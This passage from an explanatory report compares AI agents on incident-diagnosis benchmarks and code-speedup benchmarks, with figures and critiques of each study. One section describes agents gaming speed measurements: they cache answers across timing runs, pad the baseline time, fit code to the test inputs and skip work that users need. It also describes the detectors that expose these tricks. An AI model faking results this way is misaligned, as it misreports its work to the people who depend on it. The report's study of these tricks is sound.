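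More querying didn't make up for a bad investigation. With Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai averaged 43.1 rounds of queries when it was right and 50.7 when it was wrong. It also ran more rounds when it was wrong with Sonnet.

This kind of analysis is prone to hindsight bias, because almost any failed search looks careless to someone who knows where the fault was. Lu and colleagues also examined correct runs, on a second set of faults. The correct runs contained 0.71 of the listed error types on average, while incorrect runs contained 3.29. People who know how a run ended may still look harder for errors in the failures, but the gap is large.

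The researchers then tried to prevent the errors by adding DiagGuard, which shows the agent what data exists before its first query, warns it about commonly skipped checks, and makes it compare its draft answer with the evidence. In one incident, a slow disk under a database node delayed requests several services away. ThinkDepth.ai wrongly identified the advertising service, which always produces many anomalies, as the cause and never checked storage. It found the faulty node when it was run with DiagGuard.

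DiagGuard improved accuracy in all 14 tested combinations of agent, model and data. In the most thorough test, with 400 incidents and five repetitions, ThinkDepth.ai's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5% with Doubao, another inexpensive model. But the share of runs with misread telemetry, measured on the second set of faults, did not change significantly (11.8% before and 13.6% after). It seems easier to make an agent look in more places than to make it interpret what it finds correctly.

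### One fault in a live system

Clark and colleagues argue that recordings leave out the skill a test should measure, which is forming an explanation, probing the system and watching how it responds. Wang and colleagues object that in live systems the same planted fault can be severe in one run and mild in the next, depending on traffic and retries, so two agents may not face the same problem. Saved responses of the kind Wang and colleagues use seem better for comparing models on diagnosis, but only a live system can show whether a repair worked.

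AIOpsLab and ITBench, the two suites from the Stratus tests, date from 2025 and have several weaknesses. AIOpsLab scores detection, localization, root cause analysis and mitigation as separate problems, although in a real incident each step depends on what the engineer learned in the one before. ITBench, as noted earlier, often accepts a restart of the application's pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs software) as a repair. In both suites, the program that causes the fault runs as a visible component, so an agent can get around the task by switching that program off, which no engineer can do with a real bug.

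Clark and colleagues designed SREGym to close these loopholes. It hides the fault injector from the agent and checks the state of the live system, including whether users' requests succeed, instead of checking whether the alert has gone. Of its 90 problems, 34 come from AIOpsLab and ITBench, 43 are similar to those, and 13 involve new kinds of failure, such as disk faults.

The agent first submits a written diagnosis, then attempts a repair and reports when it has finished. It doesn't learn whether the diagnosis was right. Sonnet 4.6 grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it names the component where the fault began, and the agent needs seven yeses to pass. The grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses, which suggests that it didn't favor the two tested agents that also ran on Sonnet 4.6.

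In half of the runs, Clark and colleagues added the harmless disturbances mentioned earlier, such as restarting an unrelated pod or dropping some network packets, which they call noise. Every five minutes, the framework picked two disturbances at random and kept each going for two minutes. The results below are from 2026, with three runs per problem. Each cell gives the success rate without noise, then with it.

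| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Noise lowered the three stronger combinations' diagnosis scores by about ten percentage points. It made little difference to mitigation, except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, which dropped 17 points. Stratus often ran out of time when there was noise, which suggests it spent the half hour investigating disturbances that would have gone away by themselves.

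### New kinds of failure

The agents did much worse on unfamiliar failures than on familiar ones, which the overall averages don't show. Without noise, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems from the older suites but only 28.2% of problems of the 13 new kinds. Codex dropped from 57.8% to 15.4%, and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 from 63.7% to 17.9%.

Claude Code's drop almost disappears with noise, where it scored 52.0% on the old problems and 48.7% on the new ones. Noise is unlikely to make hard problems easier, and the samples are small. With 13 new problems and three runs of each, Claude Code succeeded in 11 of 39 runs without noise and 19 of 39 with it, so chance probably plays a large part. Codex and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 did far worse on the new problems with or without noise, so the general finding is firmer than the figure for any one agent.

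In one of the new problems, a disk intermittently fails to read data. The databases on that machine crash with an input/output error message, which should make an engineer suspect the disk. Stratus, Claude Code and Codex each had three attempts without noise, and all nine attempts failed. No diagnosis received more than two of the nine possible yeses. The agents blamed dropped connections, too many users or the application's handling of the error. None suggested reading the operating system's hardware messages or the disk's health report, both standard steps.

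The agents also had trouble with faults that need two conditions at once. In SREGym's metastable failures, such as the retry storm in the hotel application, a bad setting triggers the overload and a limit on processor time or memory makes the system vulnerable to it. The agents usually found the bad setting, since it shows up in traces, but almost never found the limit, which produces no error. Codex found the limit once, but then dismissed the bad setting as a mere consequence. No agent identified how the two worked together in any run.

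### The first plausible anomaly

Clark and colleagues saw that agents tend to settle on the first plausible anomaly when there is noise. Agents also do this without noise, because every real application has oddities unrelated to the current fault.

In one problem, the frontend of an online shop was missing a setting that it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code looked at the frontend in any of their runs, because both stopped looking once they had found something else that seemed wrong. Stratus declared that a different component's low memory limit was the cause and raised the limit. Claude Code focused on the tracing system.

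Agents sometimes see the right evidence and still misdiagnose the fault. In another problem, a database had an invalid password, so the service that depended on it kept crashing. The agents saw that the application could reach the database over the network but couldn't log in, which points to a password problem, not a memory shortage. They still often blamed low memory. In one run, the agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password as a possible cause, but settled on memory.

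In a third case, the agent produced a detailed but wrong explanation. The fault was a setting that forced programs to collect garbage far too often. The agent saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds between two services in the traces and concluded that someone had added a network delay of about 150 milliseconds in each direction. It then proposed removing a network rule that didn't exist.

Agents repaired the fault in 68 to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis, compared with 22 to 62% after a wrong one. A correct diagnosis therefore helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for repair. For Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 and no noise, the two results columns imply that about 30% of successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis.

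An agent that sees its repair fail, reconsiders and finds the real cause is following good practice, but it gets no credit for the second diagnosis because only the first one counts. When a familiar remedy happens to work despite a wrong diagnosis, customers won't mind, but engineers who later read the agent's report will learn the wrong lesson from the outage.

### A stream of overlapping faults

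In all these experiments, someone tells the agent that there is an incident, and each incident ends before the next begins. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) removed both conditions and reported the worst results for agents.

The experimenters planted about 60 faults in a running application over an hour, at an increasing rate, and watched for another half hour. They removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, so about six were active at a time on average, with a peak of 10 or 11. Some faults were ordinary-looking code changes that had passed the service's tests. For example, a new price check read only the whole-number part of a price, so it rejected every product under a dollar.

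Every two minutes, the agent receives the history of alerts and its own notes, and has 110 seconds to investigate and act. It isn't told about new faults. It can restart a service, roll it back or change its settings, or write and deploy a patch.

Tian and colleagues score three stages for each fault. The agent has to connect an alert from the fault with an incident (correlation), name the responsible service and the file or setting at fault (localization), and repair it before the experimenters remove it. The overall score is

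Score = 100 · (1 − d/2) · (1/|F|) · Σ (a + ab + abc)/3

where *F* is the set of faults, the sum runs over all of them, and *a*, *b* and *c* are 1 if the agent completed correlation, localization and repair, and 0 if not. The products enforce the order, so a repair earns nothing here unless the agent has also correlated and located the fault. The value *d* is 1 if the agent attempted any forbidden operation during the run, such as reading protected passwords, and 0 otherwise.

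For example, if the agent completes all three stages for one fault, two for a second and only correlation for a third, it earns 3/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to 2. Dividing by three faults and multiplying by 100 gives a score of 66.7. One forbidden attempt halves the score to 33.3, even if the policy layer blocked it.

An agent that located every fault and repaired none would also score 66.7. The total is therefore a poor measure of repair, and the separate columns below are more useful. The second-to-last column shows the number of requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, as a percentage of the number in a run where nobody intervened. A value above 100% means users were worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

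| Agent and model | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Failed or slow requests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92.1% | 41.3 |
| Runbook, no model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111.0% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 84.5% | 31.3 |
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 150.5% | 23.5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 85.6% | 20.4 |
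| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 80.7% | 14.3 |

Runbook contains no AI. It opens one incident for each service named in an alert and looks up the response in a fixed table, so a high error rate leads to a rollback and a crashed pod leads to a restart. It scored higher than 17 of the 18 combinations of agent and model.

Only Keep-agent scored higher, and it also leaves much of the work to rules. The rules group the alerts, and the model then makes one plan per turn. RAG uses the same prompt and retrieves the same telemetry, but its model has to group the alerts too. With Kimi K2.5, Keep-agent scored 41.3 and RAG 23.5. With GPT-5.6 Luna, they scored 31.3 and 8.2. Ordinary software seems better suited than a model to grouping alerts.

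No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. Only Keep-agent completed all three stages for any fault, and it did so three times. The agents did act, usually on a faulty service, but they chose the wrong remedy. ReAct, a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and calling tools, took 46 actions, 44 of them on faults that it never repaired.

Two runs show how a delay can keep the right repair from working. In both, the fault was a wrong software version that called for a rollback. Keep-agent rolled the service back three minutes after the fault appeared, and the service recovered. Claude Code also identified the right service, but first tried two settings changes that didn't help and a patch that the policy layer rejected. It got to the rollback two minutes before the experimenters removed the fault, which was too late for the repair to take effect.

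### Did the agents make things worse?

Five of the nine agents running on Kimi K2.5 ended with more failed or slow requests than the run without intervention. RAG was the worst, at 150.5% of the no-intervention level. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only ReAct exceeded that level, reaching 100.8%.

These percentages are uncertain because Tian and colleagues compare each result with a single recording of the untouched application, and live systems vary. One of their agents, Orbit, never changed anything, so it should have scored 100%, but it scored 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other. OpsMem took only five actions in three runs with Kimi K2.5 and ended at 124.3%. Harmful actions could explain that result, but so could chance variation.

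A result of 103 or 111% therefore proves nothing by itself. RAG's 150.5% is more worrying, because the agent took 68 actions and nearly half of them were on services with no active fault, which could plausibly harm customers. Repeated runs without intervention would show how much the percentage varies by chance, and would take few resources because they need no model.

None of the agents attempted a forbidden operation. Whatever harm they did came from permitted actions such as restarts and rollbacks.

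### How much to make of the low scores

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that engineers don't deal with six simultaneous faults on a normal day, and say they chose the load to put the agents under stress. They also ran ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on shorter schedules. It repaired 50.0% of the faults when there were five in a run and 18.3% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the full test. But faults in the short runs stayed until the end, so the agent had more time as well as fewer faults to repair, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

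In the same runs, as in SREGym, an agent repaired faults it had not correctly diagnosed. With five faults, ReAct repaired half of them but located only 20%, so it repaired at least 30% without a correct diagnosis. The scoring somewhat overstates this gap because it counts a diagnosis as wrong if it describes the right cause in unexpected words.

The time limit matters too. Among the methods that repaired anything, the median repair took between seven and thirteen minutes, while the faults lasted four to twelve. Many faults must have ended before a typical repair could finish. But a lack of time for reasoning can't fully explain the low repair rates, because Runbook does no reasoning and repaired only 2.4% of faults.

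Each method had only one run per application, so small differences between agents mean little. When Tian and colleagues gave ReAct three different schedules of faults on the same shop application, it scored 20.1, 17.0 and 7.3, although one of those runs also used different machines.

The objection to the models is harder to answer. Tian and colleagues kept the cost below $8 a run because, they reasoned, operations teams handle many alerts every day. They acknowledge that neither model is the most capable available. GPT-5.6 Luna is newer than the GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 used in SREGym, but it is a budget model. It scored higher than Kimi K2.5 with six of the nine agents and lower with three, so being newer didn't help much.

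A stronger model would probably locate more of the faults. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, changing from Qwen to Sonnet 4.6 added almost 11 percentage points, while the three best agents on Qwen were within two points of each other. It is less certain that a stronger model would repair more faults, because larger models are often slower, and a slower model has fewer chances to look, act and check the result in a 110-second turn. To find out whether a frontier model could run its service overnight, a team would have to test the model with the team's own alerts and deadlines.

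## Experiments on making software run faster

An agent that speeds up working software usually has time to measure the effect of each change. But noise can make the measurement misleading, and an agent can improve the measured result without making the software faster for its users.

The agent profiles the program, edits a bottleneck (a part slow enough to be worth changing), tests the result and measures again. If the gain doesn't reappear in a fresh set of benchmark runs, the agent should discard the edit, because it has probably made the code more complicated without making it faster.

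### Speedup, noise and averages

Speedup is the old time divided by the new time, so a program that goes from 100 ms to 50 ms has a speedup of 2, usually written 2×. An edit that affects only part of the program gives an overall speedup of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of run time that the part used to take and s is the speedup of that part. Halving a function that takes 20% of run time gives 1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 1.11×. Even deleting the function would give only 1.25×. An agent that skips the profiler can therefore do excellent work on code that hardly matters.

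Small gains are hard to tell from noise. Suppose a program takes 100 ms on average, single runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 ms, and an edit really does save 2 ms. With ten runs of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 5·√(2/10), about 2.2 ms, which is larger than the gain. A significance test at the 5% level would detect the gain only about one time in seven. To detect it 80% of the time, each version needs

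n ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · 5² / 2² ≈ 98 runs

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for the 5% level and for 80% power. A 10 ms gain would need only about four runs a side, because the formula divides by the square of the gain. At this level of noise, the 40 benchmark runs allowed in the invented search-service specification would be plenty for its 10% target but far too few to confirm a 2% gain. Meta's FBDetect, which looks for small regressions in production, can draw on far more measurements than a single test machine provides.

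Trying many edits makes false gains more likely. If an agent tries 20 edits that do nothing and tests each at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look like a significant speedup. Measuring the edit that looked fastest again exposes most of these false gains.

The choice of average also affects the reported speedup. If one program becomes 10× faster and another stays the same, the arithmetic mean of the speedups is 5.5× and the harmonic mean is 1.82×. If each program used to take 100 seconds, the pair now takes 110 seconds instead of 200, a speedup of 1.82×, so the arithmetic mean overstates the saving in computing time.

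### Tasks taken from experts' changes

Most recent experiments draw on two sets of tasks from 2025. *GSO* has 102 tasks based on changes that expert developers made to real code, including the data-analysis library pandas. The agent receives the code from before the expert's change and a script that runs the slow part. It succeeds if its patch passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup. Opt@1 is the share of tasks solved in a single attempt. The GSO leaderboard also offers a hack-adjusted score, which penalizes patches that a detector identifies as false gains.

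SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks of a similar kind. It times patches only on the script that the agent has seen, while GSO also times them on hidden workloads. Each task's score is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. If the patch breaks something, the agent scores as if it had left the code unchanged. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the task scores. The only result on LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page, last updated in June 2026, is a self-reported 0.348 for the model MiniMax M3.

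A few failed tasks can pull that score down sharply, so it doesn't mean "a third as good as an expert". A model could match the experts on 90 of 100 tasks and still score 0.345 if it broke the other ten and the experts had made those ten 20× faster. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of these task sets, found that in practice the scoring rule gives the ten worst tasks between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight. GSO and SWE-fficiency also rank agents differently. Among eight submissions made to both, nine of the 28 possible pairs came out in the opposite order.

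The auditors also reran the experts' own patches on four common types of Google Cloud machine. The patches met the original validity rules on every machine for 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks, but for only 39 of GSO's 102. So for most GSO tasks, whether the expert's patch counts as a valid speedup depends on the machine. On 85.3% of the 450 tasks that remained valid on every machine, at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the expert. Because this figure takes the best of ten submissions, it overstates what a team could expect from any one agent.

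### Profiling for the agent

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PerfAgent* that agents fail at these tasks because they miss the real bottleneck, stop after the first modest gain, and test too little. Their PerfAgent workflow addresses each problem without relying on the agent to remember to do so.

The workflow first runs a profiler on the slow script for ten seconds, recording 100 times a second which function is running. It discards the setup work, groups the rest by function and has a language model briefly summarize the result. The agent reads the summary, edits the code and submits a patch. The workflow then rebuilds the software and runs the tests the patch affects. If anything fails, the agent gets the error message. If everything passes, the agent gets the measured speedup, a new profile and a prompt to continue. After at most five submissions, the workflow keeps the fastest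 correct patch.

One GSO task was to speed up text replacement in NumPy, a numerical library. Python's built-in profiler covers only Python code, so it couldn't show that 80% of the time went on creating an object in C for every piece of text. The agent's first two patches added shortcuts around this code and reached speedups of 1.40× and 2.36×. New profiles still pointed to the object creation, so the agent wrote a dedicated C function, which raised the speedup to 5.56×. A fourth patch reached 5.87× and a fifth 5.85×. Deng and colleagues call the fifth a slight regression, but their timings varied by almost 3% on average, so the 0.3% difference is too small to show which patch was faster.

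They ran the workflow on GSO and on SWE-fficiency-Lite, a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks, with a budget of $5 per task. They also tested versions of the workflow with parts removed. The table gives hack-adjusted Opt@1 scores for GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. OpenHands is a general coding agent.

| Agent or workflow | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 19.6% | 26% |
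| Codex | 17.7% | 39% |
| Agent with profiling instructions in its prompt | 16.7% | 44% |
| Loop with timing only | 29.4% | 46% |
| Loop with timing and tests | 20.6% | 46% |
| Loop with timing and profiles | 34.4% | 57% |
| PerfAgent (timing, tests and profiles) | 39.2% | 74% |

On GSO, running the profiler for the agent helped, but telling the agent how to use one did not. The profiles seem to matter most when the slow code is below the Python layer. On tasks where the expert had changed C or another low-level language, PerfAgent matched the expert 31.7% of the time, compared with 11.7% for OpenHands. PerfAgent was also ahead on the Python-only tasks, 50.0% to 31.0%.

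The agent scored lower on GSO with test feedback but no profiles than with timing alone, although more of its patches were correct. It may have responded to failed tests by making safer, smaller edits. Each version was run only once, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, but the main comparison, between PerfAgent and OpenHands, is firmer. On GSO, PerfAgent matched the expert on 27 tasks where OpenHands didn't, and the reverse happened on seven. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, the counts were 52 and four.

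Deng and colleagues tested whether PerfAgent's gain came simply from getting more attempts. They ran OpenHands five times per task and picked its best patch using the hidden test results, which no real team would have. OpenHands reached 26.5% on GSO at $11.01 per task, compared with PerfAgent's 39.2% at $2.88. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, OpenHands reached 68% against PerfAgent's 74% and cost more than twice as much.

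PerfAgent's advantage over OpenHands depends partly on the model. With Kimi-K2, an open model from 2025, PerfAgent scored 5.9% on GSO and OpenHands scored 3.9%, a difference of two tasks. Deng and colleagues observed that open models struggled to pick out the relevant parts of a profile and to turn them into working changes.

### Averages over tasks that stopped early

The workflow allows five submissions per task, but many tasks ran out of budget sooner. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, it produced a first patch for 89 of the 100 tasks, a third for 40 and a fifth for only six. An average for the fifth submission therefore depends on how the tasks that had already stopped are counted.

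Deng and colleagues give two accounts of how they average speedups when a task has no new patch. In the text, they say the task's latest patch stays in the average, but in a chart caption they say the fifth SWE-fficiency-Lite average covers only five tasks. The difference can be large. If two tasks both reach 2× and only one goes on to 4×, the harmonic mean is 2.67× with the stopped task included and 4× without it.

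The published averages of 1.70×, 2.49×, 2.64×, 2.67× and 2.67× fit the text better than they fit the caption. If the last two covered only the tasks still running, the average would have barely changed while the group shrank from 17 tasks to six, which is unlikely. If the stopped tasks remain in the average, it levels off mainly because few tasks were still running, so it doesn't show that the agent had run out of optimizations to try.

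Deng and colleagues checked this by doubling the budget to $10. The average rose from 2.73× after the first submission to 4.02× after the fifth, although the agent made a fifth submission on only 12 tasks. The larger budget had much less effect on the share of tasks on which the agent matched the expert, which rose from 74% to 77%.

On GSO, the average speedup rose from 2.5× to 6.4× over five submissions, measured on the script that the agent was working on. PerfAgent lost to OpenHands on seven GSO tasks, and on three of them its patch did well on the script but less well on the hidden workloads.

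### More correct patches, few faster ones

Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Opt*, were more careful about noise than the other experimenters. They collected 102 expert optimizations from pandas, scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and xarray (a library for labeled arrays). Each task has 2 to 24 workloads that vary in input size and kind, so a patch that speeds up operations on large tables but slows them down on small ones doesn't count as an unqualified success. They measured both time and memory use.

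Run times on the same machine can vary with how the operating system schedules the work, and restarting a program can change where it is placed in memory. The researchers therefore repeated their measurements in several newly started containers (isolated copies of the software environment). For each version, they computed the width of a 90% confidence interval as a percentage of the average, both within and between containers. A change counted only if it was at least twice the largest of these widths. For example, if the widest interval ran from 98 to 102 ms, a change had to be at least 8% to count.

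This is more than twice as strict as the usual test at the 5% level, so the results leave out some small but real gains. Such gains may be worth having in a company with thousands of servers.

Six models first wrote a patch from a single prompt. Three of them then worked as agents in OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, with up to 50 steps to explore the code and run commands. They couldn't see the performance tests. The single-prompt columns below come from runs where the model received the files the expert had changed.

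| Model | Correct patches, single prompt | Correct patches, agent | Detectable change in run time, single prompt | Detectable change in run time, agent | Mean speedup in those agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.4% | 85.3% | 3.9% | 14.7% | 1.18× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 84.3% | 2.0% | 14.7% | 25.29× |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 50.0% | 94.1% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 1.29× |

The experts' patches detectably changed run time in 93.1% of tasks, with a mean speedup of 15.48×. Sarıkayak and colleagues conclude that working as an agent makes a model's patches more correct but doesn't make the software faster. This conclusion is slightly overstated, because the share of tasks with a detectable change rose for all three models when they worked as agents. That share is still far below the experts', and it may include slowdowns, which also count as detectable changes.

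Sonnet 4.6's mean speedup of 25.29× is an arithmetic mean over only 15 tasks, so it is weak evidence that the model beat the experts. If fourteen tasks gained 1.2× and one gained 360×, the arithmetic mean would be about 25×, but the harmonic mean would be under 1.3×. Sarıkayak and colleagues also attribute the figure to individual cases. In the single-prompt runs, Sonnet's largest gains came from one xarray task, in which the old code went through the data repeatedly when once was enough. The patched code ran about 100× faster on the largest inputs, but the speedup was much smaller on small ones.

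The comparison also favors the experts because the researchers started from changes that developers had labeled as performance improvements, merged and announced in the release notes. This selection left out experts' failed attempts, while every failure by an agent counts. The 93.1% therefore shows that a measurable gain was available in most tasks, but it is a poor measure of how often experts succeed when they set out to speed up code.

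### Planted slowness and an audit of the agent's steps

For *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model write deliberately slow C programs based on open-source code. The programs were slow because of problems such as poor compiler settings, scattered memory access and work that could have run in parallel but didn't. An expert picked 12 of about 28 tasks, choosing ones that were neither too easy nor impossible. Each of seven combinations of model and coding tool then attempted every task once on a Windows computer.

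A speedup counted only if the patch passed correctness tests that the agent hadn't seen. An automatic screen flagged suspicious results, and an expert reviewed what the agent had done. If the gain came from a shortcut, Cui and colleagues discarded it and had the agent repeat the task under stricter rules.

No combination won more than four of the 12 tasks. On the task about build settings, no combination achieved more than a 1.28× speedup, while most exceeded 10× on the graph-search task. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, made the text-processing program 23.5× faster in OpenCode but only 1.04× faster in Claude Code.

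The average speedups, which are geometric means, can also mislead. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 has the highest average, 9.9×, but did not have the best result on any task. Its average covers only ten of the 12 tasks, because it had no valid result on the two where all the others gained little. On those same ten tasks, Opus 4.7 in OpenCode averages 10.3×, compared with 7.4× on all 12.

Cui and colleagues take their results as evidence that the coding tool matters as well as the model. It probably does, but single runs are weak evidence for it. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached 23.2× on one of the database tasks in the main experiment. In a later pilot on the same task, the first sessions with the same tool and model reached 1.65× and 2.39×. Unless something about the task had changed, luck can matter more than the choice of tool.

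In that pilot, each agent wrote a summary of what it had tried, and a new session continued from there. All eight second sessions improved on the first, by between 1.02 and 2.48 times. The new sessions also gave the agents more working time, so the summaries may not have caused the improvement.

### How a measured gain can be false

An agent can produce a large measured speedup without making the program any faster for its users. It can do this in several ways, some of which resemble ordinary engineering.

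Agents can tailor the code to the test input. In one case from PERFOPT-Bench, an agent studied how the validation program called the code and rewrote it to fit those calls. Developers also specialize software for its usual workload, so Cui and colleagues ask whether the gain would persist on equivalent but different data. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this with a public score that the agent sees and a private score that the researchers keep. A gain counts as false if only the public score improves.

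Caching results is the most common trick in SWE-fficiency-Lite. The timing script runs the same calculation many times and averages the times. An agent can save the result of the first run and return it on all the others, so the average time falls to almost zero. Agents added such caches to pandas for joining indexes, rendering tables and dropping empty rows. Caching can be a real improvement if users often repeat the same request, but here the calculation was repeated only to measure its speed. Agents that optimize code for graphics processors also use this trick. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes programs that recognized an input by its memory address and returned the saved output.

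An agent can also tamper with the measurement. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) documents an agent asked to make a matrix multiplication 4× faster. The agent cut the number of timing runs from ten to two, added 50 ms to the old version's recorded time and made a superficial edit to the program. It reported a speedup of 5.1×, of which 4.7× came from the changes to the measurement. Adding a constant to the old version's time inflates the speedup more when the program is short. If both versions take 12.5 ms, the false baseline is 62.5 ms and the speedup appears to be 5×.

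Finally, agents can leave out work that users need. One SWE-fficiency-Lite task timed how long xarray takes to print large arrays. For very large arrays, the agent's patch formatted only the first and last rows. The correctness tests passed because they used smaller arrays. In another case, an agent made the plotting library matplotlib postpone a rotation until other code used the result, which the timing script never did. A program that drew the rotated shape would have saved much less time. Postponing work can be sensible, though, and whether this patch was a cheat is debatable.

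### How often it happens and what exposes it

Deng and colleagues combined two detectors. In one, a language model compares the patch with the expert's solution and the tests. The other looks for code that behaves differently when it detects that a timing loop is calling it. The researchers also reviewed every flagged patch by hand. The table shows how many of the patches that seemed to match an expert were false gains.

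| Agent and task set | Seemed to match the expert | False gains among them |
|---|---|---|
| Timing-only loop, GPT-5.1, SWE-fficiency-Lite | 62 | 18 |
| The same loop, timing only the first run | 49 | 3 |
| PerfAgent, GPT-5.1, GSO | 45 | 5 |
| PerfAgent, Kimi-K2, SWE-fficiency-Lite | 46 | 14 |
| OpenHands, Kimi-K2, GSO | 10 | 6 |

The second row shows the results after a small change to the timing script so that only the first run counted, which made stored answers useless. Fourteen of the 18 false gains in the first row had relied on stored results or something similar. The apparent score fell by 13 tasks, while genuine successes rose from 44 to 46.

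*hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, a post about GSO's detector, reports a false-gain rate of 1 to 5% under the usual 95% threshold and higher rates under looser ones. A strict threshold filters out crude tricks that produce only a modest speedup, but not tricks that cut the measured time to almost nothing.

In PERFOPT-Bench, the shortcuts were recognizable by their extreme speedups. The raw speedups included 107.9×, 110× and 492.8×, while no verified result is above 23.5×. The audit found seven cases in 84 combinations of agent and task, six with GPT-5.5 and one with Kimi K2.6. This may be an undercount, because a single expert reviewed only the suspicious results, and a shortcut that produced a believable 3× speedup could have gone unnoticed. In six of the seven cases, the agents obtained a valid result under the stricter rules, with speedups from 1.0× to 13.1×, so some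 of them had cheated on tasks where a large valid speedup was available.

Each of the other checks counters a particular trick. Running the tests on fresh inputs exposes code written for the old ones, and copying the inputs between runs defeats programs that identify them by memory address. SOL-ExecBench copies inputs in this way and also checks whether the program has interfered with the timing. Denying the agent write access to the timing script would have prevented the matrix trick. A guard metric on memory would reveal some of the larger stores of saved answers, but not the small ones.

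None of these checks covers everything. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a language model acting as judge can miss a subtle trick or reject a legitimate shortcut. Hidden correctness tests alone are insufficient, since a program can pass them by returning saved answers that are correct.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic has reported far larger gains from a task it gives to each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to cut its running time as far as it can, and the faster version must pass the same checks for correctness as before. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours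 to reach a 4× speedup.

Anthropic reports these figures for its own products, and outsiders can't check them without the task. It describes correctness checks but no audit of the agent's steps like the one in PERFOPT-Bench. Anthropic does caution that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that the result shouldn't be read as a speedup of real training.

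A speedup of 52× means that at least 98% of the original running time was avoidable. The experts' median speedup on GSO, 2.43×, removes about 59%. The starting code in Anthropic's task must have been very inefficient, at least by the standards of a widely used library.

Human programmers can also make training code much faster, given time. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, describes a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup. The contest isn't equivalent to Anthropic's task, because contributors could change the training method as well as the code, and one of them introduced a new optimizer that AI companies later adopted. Still, the result suggests that a 4× speedup in an afternoon is a poor guide to the best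 that people can do.

The comparison between Anthropic's models is more informative than the speedup multiple itself. On the same task, the newest model achieved a much larger speedup than the model from a year earlier. If the correctness checks are sound, this is strong evidence that the models have become better at improving a program when the score is clear and feedback is fast.

### Why the results differ so much

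Differences in the starting code probably explain much of the spread. Cui and colleagues planted inefficiencies in their programs, so there was usually a large one to find. The pandas and NumPy developers have been removing inefficiencies for years, and those that remain are often in C code or involve several layers. A company's busiest services are likely to resemble NumPy more than a program with planted faults.

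Feedback matters too. In Anthropic's task and in PerfAgent, the agent learns after each attempt how fast the measured workload now runs. The agents in SWE-Opt had to build their own tests and guess which inputs would be measured, so some may have sped up the wrong ones. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, better feedback doubled the GSO score with the same model, which supports this explanation.

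The scoring rules widen the gap further. If an agent achieves a 2× speedup on a task where the expert achieved 2.43×, it reaches only 82% of the expert's speedup, so it fails the task on GSO. The same patch would score 0.82 on SWE-fficiency, count as 2× in PERFOPT-Bench and easily pass the noise filter in SWE-Opt.

The models and budgets also differ. GPT-5.1 had a budget of $5 per GSO task, the SWE-Opt agents had a limit of 50 steps, and none of the academic experiments used Mythos Preview. A stronger model might come much closer to the experts on GSO or SWE-Opt, but the 52× result doesn't show that it would, because nobody has published a GSO-style expert comparison for Anthropic's starting code.

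## Company reports from production systems

Outsiders learn how agents perform in production mostly from what companies publish about their own systems. These reports describe real faults and traffic, whereas test suites can only imitate production systems. However, the reports seldom compare the results with what would have happened without the agent.

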